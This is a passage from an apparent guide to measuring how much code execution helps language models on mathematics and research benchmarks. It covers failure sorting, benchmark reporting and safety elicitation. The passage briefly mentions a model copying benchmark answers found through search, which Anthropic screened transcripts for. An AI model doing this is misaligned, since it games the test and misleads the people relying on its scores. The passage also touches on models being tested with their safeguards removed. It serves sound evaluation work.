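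An apparent mathematical failure may be a coding mistake, like the wrong calculations in Codex's financial programs. A model that understands George's trip could still leave out the brackets, write `6 / 1/20 + 1/3`, and get 0.63.

Comparing results across the different wordings of a problem can partly separate the two abilities. The story version requires the model to find the equation, while the symbolic version supplies it. A model that fails the story but writes a correct program for the equation probably had trouble setting the problem up. Nath and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the wording both with and without code, and that requiring code did not consistently narrow the differences and widened them for Llama.

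The comparison with unaided answering is weak evidence about the effect of running code. In the baseline, the models had to give only a final answer, and any explanation counted as a format failure. The code condition let them write intermediate steps in Python, so any gain includes the benefit of writing out the steps.

The overall differences between the conditions were also small, with Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, between 0.03 and 0.07. They were statistically significant for stories and equations but not for equations in words. The statistics imply about 2,500 results per wording, roughly three times the 850 combinations of problem, model and condition. If the extra results are repeated runs of the same problems, the test overstated the evidence, and the differences for stories and equations would not remain significant with one result per combination.

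### Comparing the models behind the programs

Another way to look for coding ability is to keep the prompts and questions fixed and change only the model. In the original Program of Thoughts paper, Chen and colleagues did this on GSM8K with models that are now outdated. The code-trained Codex scored 71.6%, and text-davinci-002, a related model tuned to follow instructions in text, scored 60.4%. Four small open models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, scored between 8.2% and 12.7%.

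Chen and colleagues found an 11.2-point gap between Codex and text-davinci-002, which they attributed mainly to text-davinci-002's text tuning. They thought the tuning had weakened its ability to write code. Their chain-of-thought scores suggest a broader cause. Even without code, text-davinci-002 scored 46.9%, 16.2 points below Codex, and using code raised its score by 13.5 points, compared with 8.5 for Codex. The small models have no matching scores without code, so their results could reflect weak programming, weak mathematics or both.

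*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on 436 problems that required them to write a Python function. Accuracy ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on. Models were only modestly more accurate with code than with reasoning alone, so most of the 56-point spread probably comes from something other than programming skill.

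### How training to use tools changes the gain

A model's tool gain can also change because its developer has trained it to work with an interpreter. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* includes enough figures to follow this through several versions of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The accuracies below, in percent, are for BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems:

| Version | Without Python | With Python | Tool gain in points |
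|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 54.3 | 50.3 | −4.0 |
| After examples with tools only | 34.1 | 53.5 | +19.4 |
| After examples with and without tools | 49.0 | 53.0 | +4.0 |
| After the full training | 58.5 | 71.3 | +12.8 |

The training examples were solutions by a stronger model. Before training, the model scored 4 points lower with Python than without it. After training on tool examples alone, it scored 19.4 points higher with Python than without, but its accuracy with Python had risen by only 3.2 points. The other 20.2 points of the change came from a drop in accuracy without Python, where 44% of replies now reached the length limit. Adding examples without tools recovered most of that lost accuracy. The full training also included reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, and it improved both scores.

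A tool gain should therefore always appear next to the two accuracies behind it.

Headline improvements can also mix the effects of training and tools. The small model improved by an average of 14.0 points across five benchmarks, but this figure compares the trained model with Python to the original model without it. Training alone raised the average by 3.5 points, and giving the trained model Python added the other 10.5.

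Training also shapes the kind of program a model writes. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger model that supplied the examples, wrote short pieces of code, averaging 137 tokens, that reused variables from earlier runs. The researchers preferred this style because a small model could learn it more easily than long, self-contained programs. But a two-phase test requires a self-contained program, so it may underestimate a model that has learned to work in small steps.

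Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, give an example in which training reversed a ranking. They compared two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, one specialised for coding and one for general use. The average accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems, in percent, were:

| Stage | Coding model | General model |
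|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| After learning from examples with code | 33.9 | 33.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with an interpreter | 51.6 | 44.7 |

The general model scored 5.5 points higher than the coding model before the training and 6.9 points lower afterwards. One explanation is that the coding model already had useful programming skills but had not learned to apply them to mathematics with an interpreter. A test before the training would not have revealed this potential, and a test afterwards could suggest that the coding model had always been better at mathematics.

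Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also looked for habits that distinguish successful reasoning with code. They used a language model to label responses from three models on a set of symbolic tasks. Qwen3-8B, the most accurate at 66.5%, checked results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its responses. It revised failed approaches in 44%, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that these habits caused the higher accuracy.

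In a training experiment, adding examples of these habits raised the final average from 51.6% to 52.8% for the coding model and from 44.7% to 49.5% for the general model. It lowered the average for Qwen3-8B from 74.0% to 65.6%, possibly because the new examples disrupted habits the model already had. An evaluator who sees a lot of checking in a log should not assume it made the answer more accurate.

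### Code that only confirms an answer, and unfamiliar tools

A high execution rate does not always show that a model can solve problems by programming. *Beyond Accuracy* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models use tools on mathematics and research questions. In 81% of its runs on 500 competition problems, Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote down an answer before it called Python. In one example, a related model asked for the chance of winning a lottery's grand prize worked out 1/115 by hand, checked the arithmetic several times, and only then wrote a program to count the same cases.

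The prompt may have encouraged this behaviour. The prompt that Su and colleagues print for a different set of questions tells models to verify all calculations in Python before giving a final answer. If the mathematics prompt included a similar instruction, many models would have been following it. Still, a program that confirms an answer tests only whether the model can write code for a solution it already has, which is easier than finding the solution through code.

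*Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) checks whether the final answer appears in the output of any program. An evaluator can combine this test with a search of the reasoning before the program. If the answer appears in the output but not in that reasoning, the program probably produced it. If it appears in both, the program probably confirmed it. Small whole numbers often match by coincidence, and the search can miss answers that the model converts to another unit in phase two.

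Models can also fail because they are unfamiliar with a tool. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, a third of the runs by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct included a Python call that returned nothing or an error. In one run by a smaller model from the same series, the program never printed its final value. Su and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little Python tool use in training. If so, these failures reflect inexperience with the tool rather than weak mathematics.

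The most extreme case was Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained to search the web through a tool with a fixed format. Su and colleagues renamed the tool from "search" to "google_search_tool" and changed its input from a list of queries to a single query. The model made formatting errors in every run on a set of factual questions and scored 4.8%, while most of the other models scored above 50%. It scored 77.6% on the 500 competition problems using Python, so it could still reason and use tools in general.

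Before attributing a low score to weak subject ability, the evaluator can rerun some failed questions with the tool name and call format that the model's developer recommends. If the score rises sharply, the low score was mostly due to the original interface.

### A procedure for sorting failures

The three rates show how far each attempt got, but they don't show why it failed. An evaluator can find out more by sorting the wrong answers according to the log and then changing one thing at a time:

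| What the log shows | What to change | What a correct result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No program in the required format | Extract any code from the reply and run it | The format cost the model the answer |
| A crash or timeout | Add the missing library or extend the time limit, then run the same program | The sandbox caused the failure |
| A crash that remains in a working sandbox | Repair only the faulty line | The model made a coding mistake in an otherwise sound program |
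| A completed run with a wrong result | Supply the correct method in words and ask for a new program | The model had set the problem up incorrectly |
| A correct output but a wrong answer | Check the scoring, then repeat phase two from the same output | The scorer was wrong, or the mistake was a chance one |

Different types of failure need to be recorded separately. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning with a logic solver, has a single "invalid" category for replies with no code, replies the software could not read, and programs that contradicted the stated premises. After three rounds of repair, 28.7% of Llama's programs were invalid, which could reflect poor formatting, poor logic or both. None of Claude's programs were invalid, but it still misclassified 25.5% of the cases, so a valid program can still give a wrong answer.

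A visible failure may result from an earlier mistake. A program for George's trip could crash because it divides by zero, but the zero might come from a misreading of the story several lines earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at a different step from the one where it carries it out. The paper also cites a benchmark on which the best automated judges identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time. A model can help count crashes and missing programs, but its explanation of a failure needs testing.

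Both Shah and *CausalFlow* (2026) test explanations by replacing one step of a run, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the outcome changes. A two-phase test has only a few steps to replace, so this approach takes relatively little compute.

**Supplying correct code and output.** The evaluator replaces the model's program and output with a reference program and its output, then runs phase two. If the model answers correctly, the original failure came from phase one. If it still answers incorrectly, it has trouble interpreting or accepting the result. This check is most informative when the model must still work out the final answer from the output, as in the earlier question about two trains, where it had to convert 2.05 hours into a clock time. If the output is already the final answer, the model can just copy it.

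**Supplying the correct method.** An evaluator can describe the correct method and let the model write the program to find out whether it originally lacked the subject knowledge or the programming skill. A correct answer after receiving reference code does not show which was missing. For George's trip, the evaluator would explain that the times out and back add up to six hours, and that each time is the distance divided by the speed. A model that then writes a working program can code the solution but had not found it, while one that still leaves out the brackets has a coding problem.

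The evaluator can also reverse the check by asking for a formula and no program. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* to separate setting up a problem from doing the arithmetic. For a person who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, one version of the task asked for the expression 12 × (50/60), another gave the expression and asked for its value, and a third asked the original question. Without chain of thought, the models made fewer errors in writing the expression than in calculating it. Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on the calculations but only 17.6 on the expressions.

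These were older models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. The method carries over to code. If a model gives the right formula but its program gives a wrong result, the fault is most likely in the programming. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model may approach the problem differently when asked for a formula than it did when writing the program.

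In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through financial problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned that reasoning into Python. Together they scored 87.82% and corrected 91.7% of the numerical errors. An evaluator can compare several models' subject ability in the same way, by having one strong coding model write the code for all of them. The coding model must follow each plan exactly, including its mistakes. To check this, the evaluator can give it plans with deliberate errors and count how often its code silently corrects them.

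All these checks need a control, because a model may get a question right on a second attempt without help. Suppose an evaluator takes 100 questions on which the program ran but gave a wrong result. If the model solves 20 when it tries again without help and 65 when it receives the correct method, the method accounts for about 45 of the failures. The evaluator should read the programs for the 35 unsolved questions to look for coding mistakes, and check that the description of the method was clear. The evaluator can also supply the method on some questions the model originally answered correctly. If the model now fails many of those, the added text is confusing it, and the estimate of 45 is probably too low.

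## Reading and reporting scores obtained with code

An evaluator with the logs can trace a wrong answer to a missing library or a misread question, but a reader of a published score usually has only a percentage and a label such as "with tools". The label doesn't show which tools the model had, how long it could reason or how many attempts it got, and any of these can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models. Most such scores come from an interleaved tool loop, so they don't show what a model would score with two phases.

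### The Leipzig benchmark

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* is a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in April and May 2026. Its October 2026 version contains two findings about code that suggest opposite conclusions.

In early runs, the organisers let models execute code and use other computational tools. The models resorted to brute-force calculations, which led to timeouts and errors, and they generally did worse than without code. The organisers don't give scores for these runs, so we don't know how much worse. They switched off code and web search for the first published round in May. GPT-5.5 did best in that round, solving 44 questions with a single attempt at each.

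In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one. A reader could easily take this for a tool gain of 22 points, but the interpreter was not the only difference between the runs:

| | Run without code | Run with code |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | No | Yes |
| Web search | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | "xhigh" | Maximal |
| Questions left unanswered | 16 | 0 |
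| Questions solved | 68 | 90 |

The gap is too large to be chance. The model missed ten questions with code, so it got at most ten right only without code, and between 22 and 32 right only with it. Using the formula for paired results given earlier, the 95% interval at its widest is about 10 to 34 points. But this is the combined effect of code and higher effort, and we can't tell from the two runs how much each contributed. A third run, with code at "xhigh" effort, would have separated the two effects.

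There is weak evidence that the effort level made little difference. The organisers ran three Claude models at high effort because maximal effort used twice as many tokens and gave the same answers. GPT-5.6 Sol may be different, since without an interpreter it often used up its token budget on repeated web searches.

Those searches also explain many of the 16 missing answers. The model solved 68 of the 84 questions it answered, or 81%. At that rate, it would have solved about 13 of the other 16, and the gap would have shrunk from 22 points to 9. The unanswered questions were probably harder, so 13 is likely too many. Still, much of the 22-point gap may reflect how this model behaves when it can search but not calculate. A baseline with no tools could have scored higher or lower than 68.

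The choice of questions may also have affected the gain. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three of five models could solve it without tools. This filter removed some questions that were easy without code and kept those that were easy only with code, so the set leaves more room for a tool gain than an unfiltered one would.

Comparisons over time are even harder to interpret. The best result from a single attempt rose from 44 in May to 91 in September, but the September models were newer and most of them had both search and code. The questions had also been public since June, though the answers had not. One September model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran without code because its interpreter kept exceeding the provider's limit on tool calls. It solved 41 questions and left another 41 unanswered, so its score is not comparable with the 91 in the same table.

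The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the tools do. In a separate round, Claude Opus 4.7 had 20 attempts at each of the 100 questions. It was correct in 15% of its 2,000 attempts but solved 44 questions at least once, so an evaluator could accurately report either 15% or 44%. Extra attempts also helped weaker models solve two of the four questions that every September model missed.

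### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, the best AI score when the exam was released was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1, while human experts score around 90% in their own fields.

Anthropic tested two of its models both with and without tools for their system cards, the safety and performance reports it publishes with new models. The scores below for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's test, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from a reader's list of results in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The other four come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, whose results table has a row for scores with tools but no row for scores without them.

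| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 63.8 | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 63.6 | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 65.0 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 57.2 | |

Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks them first and second, respectively, on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge. The ranking doesn't show how much either model gained from tools.

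The differences in the last column reflect more than the use of code. For Mythos Preview, "with tools" meant web search, fetching web pages, running code and calling tools from within a program. The scaffold also condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens, so the model could work through up to three million tokens in total. Many questions in the exam depend on specialised facts that a model can find by searching but not by running code. On the graduate-level medical questions discussed earlier, a plain Python interpreter lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy. The 5.5-point difference for Mythos 5 could therefore be, for example, a 7-point gain from search combined with a 1.5-point loss from code.

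To separate the effect of code from the effect of search, an evaluator needs four runs: no tools, code only, search only, and both. Subtracting the search-only score from the score with both tools gives the gain from code when the model can search. Subtracting the no-tools score from the code-only score gives the gain from code when it can't. These gains may differ, because a model that can look up a result has less need to calculate it.

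Tools raised Mythos Preview's score by 7.9 points and Mythos 5's by 5.5, but this difference is too small to conclude that tools help Mythos 5 less. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1 point. The difference between the two gains depends on four scores, so its standard error is about 2 points if the scores are independent. The 2.4-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors. Question-by-question results would allow a more precise comparison.

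A model that can search may find the benchmark's answers online. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam and had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript for answers taken from such sources. Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong, which could make the score slightly too low because the model might have solved some of those questions by itself. Any copied answers that the reviewer missed would make the score too high.

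Refusals can also lower a score. In an independent run described in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong, the model was right on about 58% of the questions it answered. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. A low Fable score may therefore be partly due to those safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. Some evaluators let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Fable refused, so the resulting score is for the two models combined.

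Leaderboards often leave out such details. *Humanity's Last Exam*, from There's AI For That, ranks Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, above Claude Opus 4.7, 54.0% to 46.9%. Its test-conditions column lists chain of thought for Kimi and nothing for Opus, so a reader can't tell whether either model had search or code. The 7.1-point gap is about as large as the differences in the table above. If only Kimi had tools, the ranking might reverse in a fair comparison.

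Another leaderboard, Wizwand's *Expert-level Reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam 2,158 text-only*, lists 50.2% for the earlier Kimi K2.5. This is an average over three attempts on the text-only questions, in a format that alternates reasoning with actions, so subtracting it from Kimi K2.6's 54.0% would not give the improvement between versions.

### FrontierMath and the gap between 32% and 11%

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model, at high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use Python. Epoch AI tested the same model and got 11%. The model is now obsolete, but the case is still useful because both organizations discussed possible reasons for the gap.

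Epoch AI's scaffold also lets a model run Python, so the 21 points are not a tool gain. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay by an employee of the European AI Office, quotes three explanations that Epoch AI considered possible:

- OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold.
- It may have allowed more computation during the test.
- The two companies may have used different sets of problems.

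Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, added in a comment that OpenAI might also have taken a majority vote over several answers. He had seen the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, and said it was extremely long and that the model often caught its own errors and tried another approach. This makes extra computation a likely cause, but doesn't show how many of the 21 points it added.

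Glazer was fairly sure that no public version of the model could reach OpenAI's score of 32%. Epoch AI's 11% was therefore the better guide to what a user could achieve at the time, while OpenAI's score was better evidence of what the model could do with far more resources. A company choosing a model needed Epoch AI's figure, and someone assessing the model's possible risks needed both.

Neither figure is comparable with a current one, partly because the problems have changed. In June 2026, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, corrected 135 and removed another 12. Before then, a model that solved a problem correctly could have lost the point because the reference answer was wrong.

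The scores are also far higher now. OpenAI lists these for the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 |

Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On the 41 private problems, a score of 97.6% means 40 right and one wrong, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. A score this high leaves almost no room to measure further progress. It also doesn't show how much Python contributed. If GPT-6 Astra could solve 39 of the problems without Python, the gain from the tool would be one problem, and if it could solve only 20, the gain would be 20.

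When comparing these models, it also matters that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of its problems. The scores on FrontierMath's page are each model's highest at any reasoning effort, and picking the best of several results tends to overstate accuracy. For example, if a model has the same true accuracy at five effort settings and chance moves each score by about 4 points (one standard deviation), the best of the five will be about 4.7 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the effort setting on separate questions and running only that setting on the test.

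### What a score supports in a safety assessment

A safety assessor often has to judge whether a model could help someone do something harmful. If a model solves 20% of the relevant tasks with one run of Python, this shows that it can solve at least some of them, but not that it can't solve the other 80%. It might solve more with better prompts, more attempts or a chance to debug its code.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) show how much a scaffold can affect scores. They gave 17 models a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The model could run code in both scaffolds, so the 29-point gap came from other differences, such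 as prompts written for the benchmark and extra computation.

They then forecast future scores in two steps. First, they used a straight line to predict a model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' replies, from its release date. Then they used an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. They used only results from their simple scaffold for the low-elicitation forecast, and also included the best publicly reported results for the high-elicitation one.

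| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the elicitation level moves the forecast by almost two years. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which fits the high-elicitation forecast. That score doesn't refute the low-elicitation forecast, which was about models in a simple scaffold. But anyone who based a safety plan on the low forecast would have expected models to reach 90% about a year and a half after one had already passed it.

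The gap on Cybench is smaller. Pimpale and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores, rather than that elicitation matters less for cybersecurity. If so, an evaluator whose score matches the best public one can't conclude that the model is near its limit.

Almost every high-elicitation result comes from a different scaffold, so when one model beats another, the scaffold may be the reason. Using the same simple scaffold for every model is better for comparing them, but a strong scaffold tuned to the task is better for estimating what a model can do, so an assessor who has to do both needs both kinds of run.

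Under the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, described at the start, the level of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. A claim about misuse calls for testing the model with whatever setup a determined user could assemble, and that user would not stop after one program. A two-phase test is therefore a quick first check. A high score is already evidence of the ability, while the next step after a low score is a tool loop with more attempts and higher reasoning effort.

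If a model fails a task on all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a user who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^50), assuming the attempts are independent. This matters most for tasks where the user can easily recognise a correct result.

Safeguards can also hide an ability, so developers sometimes remove them for a test. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, where models turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The model scored 100%, but the public version refuses such requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training. These scores are evidence about the model's ability, but estimating what a member of the public could get it to do requires separate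 tests of the safeguards.

A score can also be too high to serve as a lower limit. OpenAI was concerned that its models might have already seen the older vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, so it built a new version from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5% on the original. The drop does not prove that the models had memorised anything, because the new tasks may be harder. But the original scores can't serve as a minimum for how the models would do on new vulnerabilities.

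### A reporting checklist

A report of a two-phase test should give enough detail for someone else to repeat it and for a reader to see what the score depends on:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and benchmark | Exact versions, test dates, any safeguards removed, and any questions left out |
| Prompts | Both prompts in full, any worked examples, and the type of message that carried the output |
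| Sandbox | Libraries with versions, limits on time, memory and output, network access, and any other tools, such as search |
| Attempts | The number per question, the rule for reruns, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or success in any attempt |
| Model calls | Calls and code executions per question in every condition |
| Reasoning effort | The setting, token limit and tokens used in every condition, and how the evaluator chose the setting |
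| Cost | The total and the cost per question in every condition |
| Failures by type | Counts of refusals, missing programs, crashes, timeouts, wrong results, and wrong answers after a correct output |
| Paired results | Questions right in both conditions, only with code, only without code, and in neither, with an interval for the gain |

A report should state the benchmark's version, even when its name hasn't changed. In September 2026, OpenAI listed a score of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. In November, Artificial Analysis rated the same model about equal to GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57. The most likely explanation is that the index changed, since the model had not been replaced.

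Excluding questions can affect a score just as much. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, at 5% of the cost, on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI noted that the Fable result excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had been used. Readers who know how many tasks were excluded can at least work out how much those tasks could have changed the score.

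Cost shows whether a result is practical to use or check. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. At that price, three attempts at each of 500 tasks, both with and without code, would cost about $80,000. An evaluator who can afford only one attempt per task should say so, since that explains the wide interval.

Here is how a short report might look, using the invented results for 200 questions from the earlier section on measuring the gain:

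> We tested the public version of Model M at high reasoning effort on all 200 questions, with one attempt per question in each condition and no reruns. Both conditions used two model calls. In the two-phase condition, the model ran one Python program, with a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory and no network access or search. The appendix contains the prompts, library versions and token counts. Accuracy was 70% with code and 60% with chain of thought, a tool gain of 10 points (95% interval: 4 to 16). The model answered 110 questions correctly in both conditions, 30 only with code, 10 only without code and 50 in neither. Of the 60 wrong answers with code, 4 had no program, 9 followed a crash, 5 followed a timeout, 34 followed a wrong result and 8 followed a correct output. There were no refusals. The run with code cost $24 and the run without it cost $18.

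A reader can calculate from these figures that code produced 20 more correct answers for an extra $6, or 30 cents each. The reader can also see that the time limit was not a serious problem, because accuracy with code would have risen only from 70% to 72.5% even if all five timeouts had ended in correct answers. The 34 wrong results are a much larger source of error, so the evaluator would learn more from reading those programs than from buying a faster machine.
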